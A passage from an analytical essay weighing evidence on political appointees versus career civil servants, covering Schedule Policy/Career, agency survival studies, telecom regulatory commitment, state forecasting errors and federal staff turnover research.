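If these accounts are accurate, some of the conduct was plainly wrong under any theory of the civil service. But they are anecdotes chosen by an author who had served in the same White House, and they leave out the career officials' version. A draft that an appointee considered sabotage may have been an honest attempt to write something a court would uphold, and a year of work may have included consultation and economic analysis that the private lawyer would have skipped. These interviews also cannot show how common obstruction is. Sherk himself writes that faithful staff were a majority or close to it in most agencies, though he says most staff at the EPA seemed hostile.

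OPM adds some firmer evidence. The Education Department confirmed in an official comment that career staff had not helped constructively with the rules. An information request uncovered emails in which a former Labor Relations Board employee praised colleagues' "brave resistance" to the board's general counsel. Other examples are weaker, and several are statements about what officials might do. In one, an administrative judge told her whole agency that she would not help carry out "illegal executive orders", which OPM treats as defiance and critics treat as a refusal to break the law. OPM also counts an open letter in which more than 1,000 current and former civil servants called for an appointee's resignation, which shows opposition but does not show that anyone disobeyed an order.

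The America First Policy Institute cites statistical studies. Feinstein and Wood found that agencies with conservative leaders and liberal staff change policy less often and more slowly. Spenkuch and his co-authors found that officials are less productive when their politics differ from their leaders'. An older study, which OPM also cites, found that EPA enforcement moved against President Reagan's wishes. These patterns are better evidence than interviews that political disagreement causes problems, but they do not show how. Staff may be obstructing their leaders, they may be demoralised, or leaders who distrust them may be giving them less to do.

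One critic told OPM that it had cited no case in which leaders confronted resistance, tried the existing dismissal procedures and failed. OPM replied that widespread resistance shows the procedures are inadequate. That doesn't follow, because leaders may not have tried them. OPM also says it would defer to the president's judgement even if it found the evidence unconvincing. Its case therefore ultimately rests on the constitutional argument, with the examples as support.

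### What outsiders bring

Political appointees can also improve a regulator by bringing experience that its career staff lack. The Heritage Foundation paper reports that more than half of the first President Bush's Senate-confirmed appointees came from business or universities, 53 per cent had a doctorate or a medical or law degree, and half had taken a pay cut. Appointees can also press an agency to reconsider habits that its staff no longer notice, and some career executives told Maranto that they welcomed this.

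Appointees also do political work that career officials often avoid. In Maranto's surveys, 52 per cent of Clinton appointees dealt with congressional staff at least weekly, compared with 19 per cent of career executives. Someone who expects to leave soon can argue with a senator more freely than a career official, who may need to work with that senator's party after the next election. One Clinton appointee praised people who "burn themselves out for the President" and then go home.

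Maranto answers the complaint about short tenure by noting that appointees stayed 2.6 years in a post but 3.7 years in their agency, which he considers too long for staff to wait them out. However, appointees' credentials and hours worked do not show that they improve an agency's performance. When he asked career executives about the first President Bush's appointees, 40 per cent rated them competent and 26 per cent did not, a mildly favourable result. The argument also needs only the moderate form of control, because an incoming leader can bring new aims to an agency whose inspectors all have tenure protection.

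### How far control should go

In his America First Policy Institute report, Sherk asks Congress to make all federal employees at-will. Moynihan quotes him saying in 2023 that every one of them "should serve at the pleasure of the president".

Supporters of political control appeal to the reformers of 1883, who introduced merit selection but left most dismissals unrestricted. OPM notes that employees had no right of appeal outside their agency until 1944, when veterans gained one, and that other staff gained it only in the 1970s. The reformers reasoned that a politician gains little by firing a competent official if he cannot give the vacancy to a supporter.

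That logic works against patronage, but not against a leader who wants to stop a finding. Suppose an examiner concludes that a bank owned by the president's friend is short of capital. The agency's head may gain from dismissing the examiner even if a competitive exam decides who the replacement is. Other examiners will notice, and may soften their own reports without being asked. Moynihan argues that leaders in politicised systems end up in "information bubbles" for this reason.

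OPM answers that its rule bans loyalty tests and does not permit dismissal for good-faith professional advice. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) quotes Kupor as saying that staff may disagree with the president's priorities as long as they don't try to thwart them. These limits are difficult to enforce. The Partnership for Public Service's *What Schedule Policy/Career means for the federal workforce* warns that political leaders may end up investigating complaints against themselves, because independent bodies will no longer review them. OPM officials say that staff can still go to court over discrimination or retaliation, but a dismissed examiner would then have to prove the agency's motive, whereas under tenure protection the agency must justify the dismissal.

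The evidence that fear silences staff is also weaker than defenders sometimes suggest. Moynihan describes officials who lost their jobs after giving unwelcome advice, including a Justice Department lawyer who would not recommend restoring a celebrity's gun rights. These too are individual cases, and they happened before the new rule took effect, so existing protections had not prevented them. Lewis reviews surveys of at-will states, which contain some evidence of patronage but little sign that staff became less willing to speak up or report wrongdoing. However, many respondents were personnel managers, who may not know what staff keep to themselves.

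The moderate form avoids much of this risk. A leader can overrule the examiner and take responsibility for the decision, and can dismiss one who refuses a lawful order. But it works less well against quiet delay, because it is hard to prove that a draft that took a year should have taken three weeks. Retaliation is just as hard to prove when a leader can dismiss staff without giving a reason. The choice between the two forms therefore depends on whether hidden delay or hidden retaliation is the greater danger, and the answer may differ between the officials who draft a regulator's policies and the examiners who apply them to particular firms. OPM's rule is meant to cover only jobs that influence policy, but Moynihan considers its terms too vague to set a real limit.

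## The case that stability comes from law, money and a mix of staff

A third group is less sure that it matters a great deal who does a regulator's work, as supporters and critics of career staff both assume. This group thinks a regulator lasts mainly because its statute is hard to repeal, its money is safe, courts stop leaders who ignore procedure, and enough people would object if it closed. Career staff may contribute to stability, but they may also result from it, because an agency that is already secure can more easily attract and keep professionals.

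### Which comes first

Stability may help an agency keep experienced staff, which is the problem of reverse causation. A toxicologist choosing between two agencies will probably prefer the one that looks likely to exist in 20 years. That agency then ends up with more long-serving toxicologists, even if they do nothing to make it safer from abolition. So if a survey found that the regulators with the most experienced staff had also changed least over 30 years, it would not by itself show that the staff made them stable. The problem also affects Gailmard and Patty's argument, in which officials learn the job if they expect to keep it. Tenure protection does little for that expectation if Congress may soon abolish the agency.

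Politicians also choose which agencies to professionalise, and when. *Civil Service and Patronage in Bureaucracies* models their incentives to create a professional bureaucracy instead of one that serves their private interests. *Elections and Reform* (Ting, Snyder and colleagues, 2012) studies why US states adopted civil service systems, and preliminary results from that research suggested that reform became more likely as party competition increased. Close competition may also keep rules stable by itself, because evenly matched parties find it hard to pass new laws. Professional staff and stable rules could then appear together without either causing the other.

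The same difficulty arises with independent regulators. Europe had only a few in the early 1980s and many by the end of the century. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, concludes that governments created them partly to make their commitments credible when they privatised utilities, and partly to protect their policies from later governments. A government that cares enough about keeping its promises to create an independent regulator might have kept them without one.

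### What else can hold a regulator in place

A regulator's first protection is a clear statute. A president can usually abolish an agency that exists only by executive order, but closing one that Congress created generally takes a new law. A detailed statute also protects policy. If the law sets a pollution limit, for example, a new agency head cannot relax it alone.

Money may matter even more. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole 2015), a review of research on how governments design regulators, reports that many consider self-funding the most important source of independence. Self-funded regulators collect fees from the firms they oversee. A regulator that needs money from the legislature every year remains under the legislature's control, however safe its officials' jobs are. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board's chairman, for example, gave in to the Speaker of the House because the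 board needed money from Congress. Some fear that fees make capture more likely, but Carrigan and Poole found little evidence on the question. Fee income may also let a regulator pay specialists better, which is one way that a regulator's security could produce career staff.

Many regulators have a board instead of a single head, and some statutes limit how many members may belong to one party. If five members serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, a new president who waits for vacancies cannot appoint a majority until the third year. This delay depends on members being protected from dismissal, and many US commissioners have lost that protection.

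Courts also slow down change. A regulator may have to publish a proposal, consider objections and give reasons before it changes a rule. If it skips a step, an affected firm can ask a judge to strike the new rule down. This check works only if judges are independent and the government obeys them.

Finally, a regulator is safer if the people who benefit from it are organised. Savers have a strong interest in keeping the bank regulator that protects their deposits, but they are scattered and may not notice a cut to its budget. An association that represents them can notice the cut and lobby against it.

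These protections do not always work as written. Carrigan and Poole distinguish formal independence from independence in practice, which also depends on how often staff move between the regulator and more political agencies, and on how many people or groups must agree before policy can change. They think these conditions may matter as much as the formal rules. Staff matter too. The Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, had strong legal protection but could not do the work Congress gave it.

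### How long agencies survive

Kaufman (1976) began research on the survival of agencies by asking, in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, whether government organisations are as indestructible as people believe. About 15 per cent of the US federal agencies he traced from 1923 had gone by 1973. His sample contained many old agencies that did the core work of government, so it probably overstated how durable agencies were.

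Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, used a much broader sample of 423 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. By 1997, the government had terminated 250 of them (59 per cent), and the median agency had lasted ten years. Lewis recorded which of five protections from the president each agency had: creation by statute, exemption from the president's power to reorganise agencies, exemption from normal White House budget review, fixed terms for its leaders, and limits on how many leaders could come from one party. He estimated how each protection affected an agency's expected life, allowing for its size, its function, whether it was meant to be temporary, and whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress when it began.

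All five protections were associated with longer survival. Agencies outside normal budget review had close to a 60 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 20 per cent for the others. Creation by statute raised the chance by 20 to 30 percentage points, and party limits more than doubled it. Fixed terms made less difference. Agencies with them had a 35 per cent chance, compared with 25 per cent for those without, and the evidence for this effect was the weakest of the five. A study by Snyder and Weingast, which Lewis cites, may help explain why. It found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments, despite its members' fixed terms. Once Lewis controlled for fixed terms and party limits, agencies run by boards were less durable than those with a single head.

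A new majority in Congress could repeal these protections, but Lewis argues that it often doesn't want to. The views of the middle member of Congress change slowly, while those of presidents can change sharply after an election. An agency that the president cannot easily redirect therefore stays closer to what Congress wants. Consistent with this, an agency's yearly risk of termination was 65 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. But Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies, so he had to assume that protected agencies were closer to Congress.

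The results help explain why secure agencies might attract career staff. If the risk of termination were the same every year, an agency outside normal budget review would have a 26 per cent chance of closing during a recruit's 30-year career, compared with 62 per cent for an agency under normal review. This calculation is not Lewis's, and it overstates the risk to the recruit's job, because the government almost always gives a closed agency's functions to another agency, and staff may move with them.

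The number of terminations may be the most telling result for the debate about career staff. Career officials did most of the work in federal agencies throughout the period, yet more than half of these agencies closed. Career staffing therefore does not guarantee survival, but Lewis did not measure differences in staffing between agencies, so his results cannot show whether it helps.

Reverse causation could also explain the link between the protections and survival, if Congress protects agencies that would have lasted anyway. Lewis's results held when he controlled for several measures of political conditions at an agency's creation, which reduces this worry. The budget result is less secure because Lewis knew which agencies were exempt from review but not when they became exempt, and some gained the exemption after their creation. An agency that lasts longer has more time to gain an exemption,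 so survival may explain part of the exemption's apparent effect. The exempt category is also broader than self-funded agencies, since it includes government corporations and bodies that belong to Congress or the courts.

Lewis also could not measure how much support an agency had from the people it served. That support may explain both why Congress protected the agency and why it lasted. He notes that parties in parliamentary systems, where repeal is easier, often rely on such support instead of legal protections. They deliver a policy's benefits early, spread them widely and help the beneficiaries organise.

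*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) tested Lewis's argument on 63 federal organisations created between 1933 and 1936, during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. All of them began under the same president, in the same economic crisis and with the same party controlling Congress, so political conditions at birth cannot explain why some outlived others. Just over half lasted no more than 12 years. Sixteen still existed in 2007, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. Eighty-three per cent of the closures took place while the Democrats, who had created the organisations, controlled both the presidency and Congress, so hostile successors were not the main threat.

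Boin and colleagues let the effect of each design feature vary with an organisation's age. Having a board raised the risk of closure for about the first six and a half years and lowered it afterwards. Being outside any larger department followed the same pattern, with the change at about five and a half years. Creation by law had no clear effect once they controlled for other features. A clause that set an end date also made no clear difference. Distance from the president was harmful at first and protective later on one measure, and the reverse on another.

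Boin and colleagues conclude that no combination of design features guarantees survival, and that designers should give an organisation enough flexibility to adapt. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is more speculative because they did not measure adaptation. The exact turning points also deserve little weight, since the fullest model of organisational structure estimates 20 effects from only 47 closures.

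Both studies count a merger as a termination, even if the same people continue the same work under a new name. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, it closed four narcotics agencies, although its commitment to policing drugs had grown. Kuipers later co-wrote a review of this research that proposes speaking of "transitions" instead of life and death. Both studies also concern only survival, one of the four meanings of stability.

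### Telephone regulation in five countries

Evidence on whether regulators keep their commitments comes from telecommunications. Telephone companies face the same hold-up problem as factory owners, since they cannot move their cables if a government later forces prices down. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Levy and Spiller used case studies of Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom to examine how governments overcame this problem.

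They found that a wide range of regulatory procedures could work, as long as something restrained officials from making arbitrary decisions. Without such a restraint, companies would not make long-term investments. The restraints available to a country depend on its political institutions, courts, interest groups and the capability of its bureaucracy. Skilled administrators are therefore one condition among several, and they may add to investors' fears if nothing limits their discretion.

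An earlier version of the study, *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, describes a tension between committing to stable rules and responding to changing circumstances. Some countries can safely give a regulator wide discretion because their courts and political institutions prevent abuse. Others may need rigid rules that leave officials little to decide. Levy and Spiller conclude that public ownership may be the only workable arrangement in some countries.

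From the late 1980s, Jamaica regulated its private telephone monopoly with rigid rules that left officials little discretion and kept adjusting prices so that the company could earn a required rate of return. Critics thought the return too high and the monopoly too secure. Spiller and Sampson (1993), in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, accept that the system looks inefficient in the abstract but defend it as a practical response to the government's difficulty in making believable promises to utilities. The sector became more dynamic and its service improved. If Spiller and Sampson are right, Jamaica reassured investors by limiting officials' discretion, whereas Miller and Whitford's argument relies on professionals who are free to use their judgement.

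In Britain, telecommunications investment rose sharply although the country had little experience of regulating private utilities and no constitutional protection against government discretion. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) try to explain the rise in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*. The rise at least suggests that a constitutional guarantee is not essential for such investment.

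Five case studies cannot separate the effect of good courts from that of good administrators, because countries with one often have the other. They also concern an industry in which investors mainly feared low prices. A broader comparison supports part of the argument. Trillas and Montoya's *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice* covers telecommunications regulators in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries. Measuring only the independence written into law gave a partly distorted picture, but a measure combining legal and actual independence was associated with wider access to telephone networks.

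### The argument for a mix

Even a regulator with a secure statute and budget must choose its leaders and staff. Supporters of mixing political appointees with career staff argue that the two groups make different mistakes and can correct each other's.

Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2006) tested this idea on forecasts of tax revenue in *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence*. Every US state predicts how much money its general fund will receive, and researchers can later compare the prediction with the actual total. Across all 50 states from 1987 to 2002, the forecasts missed by an average of 7.1 per cent of actual revenue.

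A governor's appointees and professional forecasters have reasons to err in opposite directions. The appointees benefit from high forecasts, which seem to leave room for tax cuts or new spending. The forecasters tend to aim low, because a shortfall does more harm than a surplus. Suppose revenue will be 100, the staff predict 95 and the director would like to announce 104. If each has to answer the other's objections, they may settle on a figure near 100. A director who knows that the staff aim low can also adjust for it. Each group also has information the other lacks.

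Some governors chose the budget director alone, while others shared the choice, usually with the legislature. In about 6 per cent of cases the head of a department chose the director without needing anyone's approval. Staff were hired either through a merit system or at the director's discretion. The table gives the average error that one of the main models predicts for each combination. Krause and colleagues published the figures for merit staff, and those for at-will staff are calculated from their estimates by the same method.

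| Who chose the budget director | Error with merit staff | Error with at-will staff |
|---|---|---|
| Governor alone | 5.9% | 10.4% |
| Governor, sharing the choice | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| Department head | 7.7% | 6.5% |

The pattern fits the argument for a mix. Merit staff did better under a politically chosen director, and at-will staff did better under a director chosen by a department head. But the evidence is much stronger for some comparisons than for others. When the governor alone chose the director, merit staffing reduced the error by about 4.5 percentage points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When a department head chose the director, the advantage of at-will over merit staff was small enough to be due to chance. So was the advantage, among merit staff, of a politically chosen director over one chosen by a department head.

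The study therefore shows fairly clearly that political control of both levels produced poor forecasts, but not that professional control of both levels did. In Krause and colleagues' model without an interaction between the two levels, the method of choosing the director made no detectable difference, while merit staffing cut the error by about 4 points. This is good evidence for merit staffing, whether or not the theory of mutual checking is right. Studies comparing individual career managers with appointees raise further doubts about whether the political half of the mix improves performance.

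Reverse causation is possible too, because states whose revenue is hard to predict may choose different personnel systems. Krause and colleagues looked at nine cases in which a state changed its system. On one measure, none of these states had unusually volatile revenue beforehand, but on another, three did. Nine cases are too few to settle the matter. The results for directors chosen by department heads also rest on fewer than 50 yearly forecasts, and one of the main tests was no longer statistically significant without Texas.

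*Politics Can Limit Policy Opportunism in Fiscal Institutions* (Krause, Lewis and Douglas 2011), a later study of the official forecasts that states adopt, argues that both political context and institutional design constrain governments' choices. The same mix of staff may therefore work differently in different states.

A forecast also differs from a regulatory decision in that it is a single number whose error becomes known within a year or two. Nobody may ever know whether a regulator's safety limit was too strict, so its appointees and career staff cannot easily show each other their mistakes. Opposite biases can cancel out in a forecast, but a regulator's two groups may lean the same way. If both hope to work for the industry later, mixing them will not make the agency tougher.

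Individual cases are even less suitable for compromise. When examiners find that a bank has broken the law and an appointee wants to protect it, a compromise between them is still favouritism. Having appointees and staff check each other seems more useful for general policy, where an appointee may raise objections the staff have overlooked and the staff can explain why a similar plan failed before.

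Finally, a mixed agency might make more accurate decisions and still change direction after every election, because it would get a new head. How far its policy changed would depend on how much the statute let the new head alter.

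## Whether career-run agencies perform better and keep their staff

The state forecasting study found that merit staff made much smaller errors than at-will staff when a governor chose their director, but forecasting revenue is only one kind of public work. Researchers have also compared management grades for US federal programmes, test results in Brazilian schools, the final cost of about a million government contracts, and corruption across countries. Most of this research covers public bodies in general, not regulators. It also mostly measures performance, not institutionalisation. An agency may perform well because of one gifted head and decline when that person leaves.

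"Career-run" can mean that a career official heads the agency, that its ordinary staff hold career jobs, or that its staff stay. American studies of performance mostly compare agencies by whether a career official heads them, because almost all federal agencies employ career staff below the head.

### Career and appointed heads

Under President George W. Bush, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) graded federal programmes from 0 to 100. Its examiners and the agencies jointly answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme. Results counted for 50 per cent of the grade, purpose and design for 20, management for 20 and planning for 10. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) matched the grades of 614 programmes to the 245 heads of the bureaus that ran them.

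| | Career head | Appointed head, no Senate vote | Appointed head, Senate-confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 69.6 | 58.7 | 63.5 |
| Average months in post | 38 | 17 | 20 |
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 37% | 25% |
| Had managed in the private or non-profit sector | 4% | 52% | 46% |
| Average programme budget | $411 million | $1,267 million | $2,206 million |

These averages are not a fair comparison, because appointees ran much bigger programmes. Lewis therefore allowed for each programme's budget and type, some features of the bureau, and political conditions when the programme began. Programmes under appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower, though a true gap of anywhere from about 1 to 10 points would fit the data. An improvement the size of Lewis's central estimate would be modest, moving a programme from the 90th percentile to the 95th.

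The administration graded the programmes itself, and politics may have influenced the grades. Programmes begun under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower than those begun under Republicans. But Lewis points out that an administration that wanted to favour anyone would probably have favoured its own appointees, so such bias would hide part of the gap between career-run and appointee-run programmes.

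A more serious problem is that presidents do not assign heads at random. If they send appointees to programmes that are hard to run for reasons other than size and type, that difficulty could explain the low grades. Lewis used a statistical technique meant to correct for this and found no sign that it had distorted his estimate, but such techniques depend on assumptions that are hard to check. He also could no longer detect the gap when he replaced the numerical scores with OMB's five verbal grades, which run from "ineffective" to "effective" and contain less information.

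The study has two further limits as evidence about regulators. Only 6.8 per cent of the programmes, about 42, were regulatory. Career officials also did most of the work under both kinds of head, so the result supports promoting career officials to head programmes but cannot show what would happen without career staff under those heads.

Agencies with more appointees also do worse on most other measures. In his 2024 review, Lewis reports that they answer requests for information from Congress and the public more slowly, and sign more expensive contracts. Their employees are less likely to report clear goals, accountability and good communication. None of these measures is very good alone, but they have different flaws, so the similar results are fairly persuasive.

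The review also reports that grades were lowest where appointees had come from the president's campaign. Part of the gap may therefore come from patronage rather than political control as such. A president who chose appointees for their knowledge of the bureau might see a much smaller gap.

### What replacing staff does to schools

The study with the most convincing design concerns Brazilian schools. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Such close results are nearly random, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be similar. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, largely avoids the problem in Lewis's data, where presidents chose which programmes got an appointee.

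A change of party led to rapid staff turnover. In *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher in towns with a new party in office, and that the hiring happened within the first few months. The turnover affected both managers and ordinary workers in several public services. In the 2018 working-paper version of the schools study, they reported a sharp rise in the replacement of headmasters and teachers in town-controlled schools.

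Test scores in those schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower than in towns where the mayor's party had stayed in power. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. The loss is small for one child, but it affected whole school systems. The American Economic Association's summary of the study shows the results for fourth- and eighth-graders one year after the election.

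In the same towns, schools outside the mayor's control showed no such effect, which rules out town-wide explanations such as a local recession. But a new mayor may also change school budgets or suppliers, so replacing staff may not explain the whole loss. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, later reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation.

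The study is good evidence that replacing public employees after an election does harm when nothing shields them from politics, but it is weaker evidence for permanent tenure. One-year results measure the disruption of changing staff better than any lasting difference between the old staff and the new. Protecting every teacher for 30 years would also have drawbacks that would not show up in a comparison around one election.

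The loss might be larger at a regulator, because an examiner probably has more to learn about particular firms and past cases than a teacher does about a new school. It would also be harder to notice, because regulators have nothing like regular school tests.

### Officials who disagree with the president

Protecting staff from being replaced after elections means many will work for leaders they voted against. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) measured how well this protection worked in the United States and what its drawbacks were. They linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data, matching about two million of 2.9 million employees.

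Civil service protections shielded career staff well from party politics under Presidents Clinton, Bush, Obama and Trump. Democrats made up about 80 per cent of political appointees under the two Democratic presidents and about 30 per cent under the two Republicans, but a change in the president's party moved the Democratic share of career staff by only about 0.2 percentage points. Career staff who belonged to the president's party got no meaningful pay advantage, and those who did not were no more likely to be transferred out of Washington.

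Spenkuch and colleagues studied procurement officers, who award and monitor contracts for goods and services. Their sample covers 1,079,923 contracts and 15,187 officers between 2004 and 2019. They compared each officer's contracts from years when the officer's party held the White House with those from years when it did not. Because they compared each officer only with himself or herself, an officer's general ability cannot explain the difference.

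Contracts ran over their initial price by 18.6 per cent on average. When officers' politics differed from the president's, the overrun was about 1 percentage point higher, or roughly 6 per cent of the average overrun. The effect appeared around both changes of president in the data and was mostly in contracts worth at least $25,000, where an officer's effort probably matters more. Complex contracts were also more likely to finish late.

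An earlier draft of the study, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), put the effect at 8 per cent of the average overrun, somewhat higher than the published estimate.

This study points more towards low morale than towards resistance, although supporters of political control cite it as evidence of resistance. Officers who disagreed with the president had workloads and contracts similar to those of other officers, so their managers do not seem to have sidelined them. In a large survey of federal employees, staff reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their agency's mission when their own party held the White House. This evidence is only suggestive, because few people would admit in a survey that they were deliberately slowing down. Still, low morale and deliberate resistance call for different remedies, and making officials easier to dismiss is unlikely to improve morale.

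The study also does not show that replacing these officers would save money. The same officers did slightly better work under another president, and their replacements would need time to learn the job. The Brazilian results suggest that replacing staff can do harm too, though contract overruns and test scores can't be compared in a common unit.

The sample leaves out the Defense Department, which awards 35 per cent of the relevant contracts. It also doesn't cover the work of writing rules or carrying out inspections. The effect could well be larger in a regulator, because staff there may object to the work itself and not only to the president. An environmental inspector might disagree with a new administration's instruction to go easier on polluters, while an officer who dislikes the president may still have no objection to buying cleaning services.

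### Who leaves when the presidency changes hands

Career staff can also respond to a new president by leaving. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, working paper 2016; journal article 2021) examines which employees leave, using the records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, a period with four changes of president.

Most career staff stayed after a new administration took office. The yearly departure rate for career senior executives rose by 1.6 percentage points, from about 8 per cent to 9.6 per cent, and the rate for supervisors rose by only 0.2 points. NBER (2017), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the researchers' calculation that these increases meant about 100 more executives and 528 more supervisors leaving each year.

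The increase was larger where an agency's outlook clashed with the president's. Government Executive's *Who Is Most Likely to Leave Government During the First Year* (2017) reports that turnover at such agencies rose to 6.5 per cent among all employees and 10.2 per cent among senior executives. Bolton and colleagues estimate that political factors raised senior turnover in some agencies by 30.9 per cent over an administration's first three years. That is a proportional increase, so a departure rate of 8 per cent would become about 10.5 per cent.

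NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections* says these findings challenge the view that career officials provide continuity. That seems too strong, because more than nine in ten senior executives stayed in a typical year even when the White House changed hands, and lower-level staff barely reacted. But the findings show that the people who leave are disproportionately those with the most influence. Lewis told *Government Executive* that new administrations are most sceptical of senior executives and may sideline them, and that these executives' experience gives them more opportunities elsewhere.

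These results are compatible with the stable party balance that Spenkuch and colleagues found, because senior executives are a tiny part of the workforce. Spenkuch and colleagues also found that more senior executives left in the last quarter of the Obama administration. New career executives were slightly more likely than usual to belong to the president's party, by 5.7 per cent under Democrats and 10.1 per cent under Republicans. A president can therefore gradually reshape the top of the career service while the rest hardly changes.

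*Controlling Agency Choke Points*, a working paper by Doherty, Lewis and Limbocker, is the study most directly about regulators. Twice a year, federal agencies must list the rules they are writing and name an official who knows about each one. The paper tracks the officials named for 957 major rules between 1995 and 2013. Most major rules are expected to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. The 866 career officials in the sample typically led the work on a rule, and the median official was responsible for one for 18 months.

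The table gives the estimated chance that an official stopped working on an unfinished rule. The 18-month figures are calculated from the six-month rates, assuming the rule remained unfinished throughout.

| Situation | Chance in six months | Chance in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| No recent change of party in the White House | 8% | 22% |
| After a change of party | 10% | 27% |
| After a change of party, for an official who had donated to the other side | 20% | 49% |

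Officials also left their rules more often in election years when the sitting president was unpopular, which suggests that some expected a change of party and left before it happened. Private-sector pay mattered about as much as politics. A one-standard-deviation rise in outside wages also raised the six-month chance of departure from 8 to 10 per cent. Job protection does not reduce departures for better pay.

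The political estimates rest on only two changes of party, in 2001 and 2009, and on few known partisans. Only 4.1 per cent of the observations involved an official who had donated to the party out of power. When Doherty and colleagues measured outside opportunities by economic growth instead of wages, most of the political effects weakened, but the extra risk for officials who had donated to the other side persisted.

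An official can also leave a rule without leaving the government. Doherty and colleagues found only eight cases of someone leaving both before the rule was complete, among the officials whose later careers they could trace. Most of the others who left a rule had presumably moved to different work within the government. The government kept their knowledge, but the team writing the rule lost at least some of it. Tenure protection does little to prevent this. A regulator could report excellent retention after an election even if newcomers were running all its most important projects.

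The federal data in these studies end in 2019 at the latest, so they predate the much larger departures of 2025.

### Which feature does the work

None of these results separates the effect of merit selection from that of tenure protection, because federal career staff are usually both hired on merit and protected from dismissal. Researchers can try to separate the two by comparing countries, since some governments hire on merit but offer little job security, and others protect staff hired through connections.

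Rauch and Evans (2000), in *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries*, asked experts how the main economic agencies in 35 developing countries hired, promoted and paid their staff. They compared the answers with ratings of each country's bureaucracy that private firms produce for investors. After allowing for income, education and ethnic diversity, they found that merit hiring was most strongly linked to good ratings. Promotion from within and career stability came next, and the importance of competitive pay was unclear.

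Dahlström, Lapuente and Teorell (2012), in *The Merit of Meritocratization*, studied corruption in 52 countries, again with an expert survey. Countries that hired by merit had less corruption, but secure careers, internal promotion and competitive pay made no clear difference. The researchers' explanation is that a minister and an official hired through an exam have little reason to cover up for each other, because they owe their positions to different things. If both owe their jobs to the same party, they may protect each other.

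This finding complicates the usual defence of career staff, which treats merit hiring and protection from dismissal as a single package. It suggests that a government could relax its dismissal rules without causing much more corruption, as long as it kept politics out of hiring. Supporters of Schedule Policy/Career could reasonably cite this finding, since that rule keeps merit hiring.

But this evidence is not strong enough to settle the matter. A moderate effect of job security could easily go undetected in a sample of 52 countries. Experts may also assume that a country with an honest government hires by merit, which would create a link between the two even if none existed. And corruption ratings do not measure expertise, so they cannot test the argument that secure officials invest more in learning their jobs. Lewis's 2024 review offers some support for job security on this point: federal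 executives who see more political interference in their agencies report investing less in expertise and are more likely to plan to leave. This support is indirect, because at-will employment makes interference easier but is not the same thing.

Evidence on protected leaders is also more favourable. In Lewis's 2007 study, programmes whose heads served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between career heads and appointees. However, fixed terms covered only about 7 per cent of the observations, and Congress may grant them to agencies that are already well run or whose work is unusually technical. Fixed terms may also help by keeping heads in post longer rather than by blocking dismissal.

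The evidence linking long service to better performance is clearer. Lewis also compared heads by their backgrounds instead of by whether they were career staff or appointees. Heads who had worked in the bureau before scored about 4 to 6 points higher. Each additional ten months in post added 2 to 2.5 points, and the benefit levelled off after roughly seven to ten years. He concludes that prior experience in the bureau and longer tenure explain why career heads did better. A policy brief from CSDI (2013), a research centre at Vanderbilt University, reports that a later study by Gallo and Lewis also found that managers who had held their posts for longer performed better.

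Neither advantage requires a career job. An appointee who had served in the bureau under an earlier president and then stayed six years would have both, and Lewis suggests that presidents look for such people. His estimates became smaller and less certain when he compared only heads within the same department, so they deserve less confidence than the overall gap.

Heads who had managed elsewhere in the public sector or worked in another federal department, however, scored no better overall than those who had not. This fits the idea that much of what officials know is useful only in one agency. It also counts against moving senior executives between agencies to broaden their experience, though Lewis notes that governments may send experienced generalists to the hardest programmes.

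The effect of professional training remains mostly untested. Bureau heads with a master's degree or a doctorate did not clearly outperform those with only a high school education, while those with a bachelor's degree did somewhat better. But a degree is a poor measure of the norms that Miller and Whitford credit to professions such as accounting, and people who reach the top of a bureau without one are probably exceptional. Private-sector management experience made no detectable difference. Experience in Congress or the White House raised a programme's score for purpose and design by 13 to 14.5 points but did not improve its planning, management or results. None of these studies compares full-time officials with part-time ones.

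## What case studies of regulators show: the EPA, the FDA and Brazil's agencies

Three histories help fill a gap in the statistical studies of career staff, none of which follows one regulator through a crisis. At the EPA, career staff came under leaders who wanted them to regulate much less. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, career scientists built unusual authority over several decades. Brazil set up its federal regulators with hardly any permanent staff of their own and created career positions at them later.

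### The EPA under Anne Gorsuch

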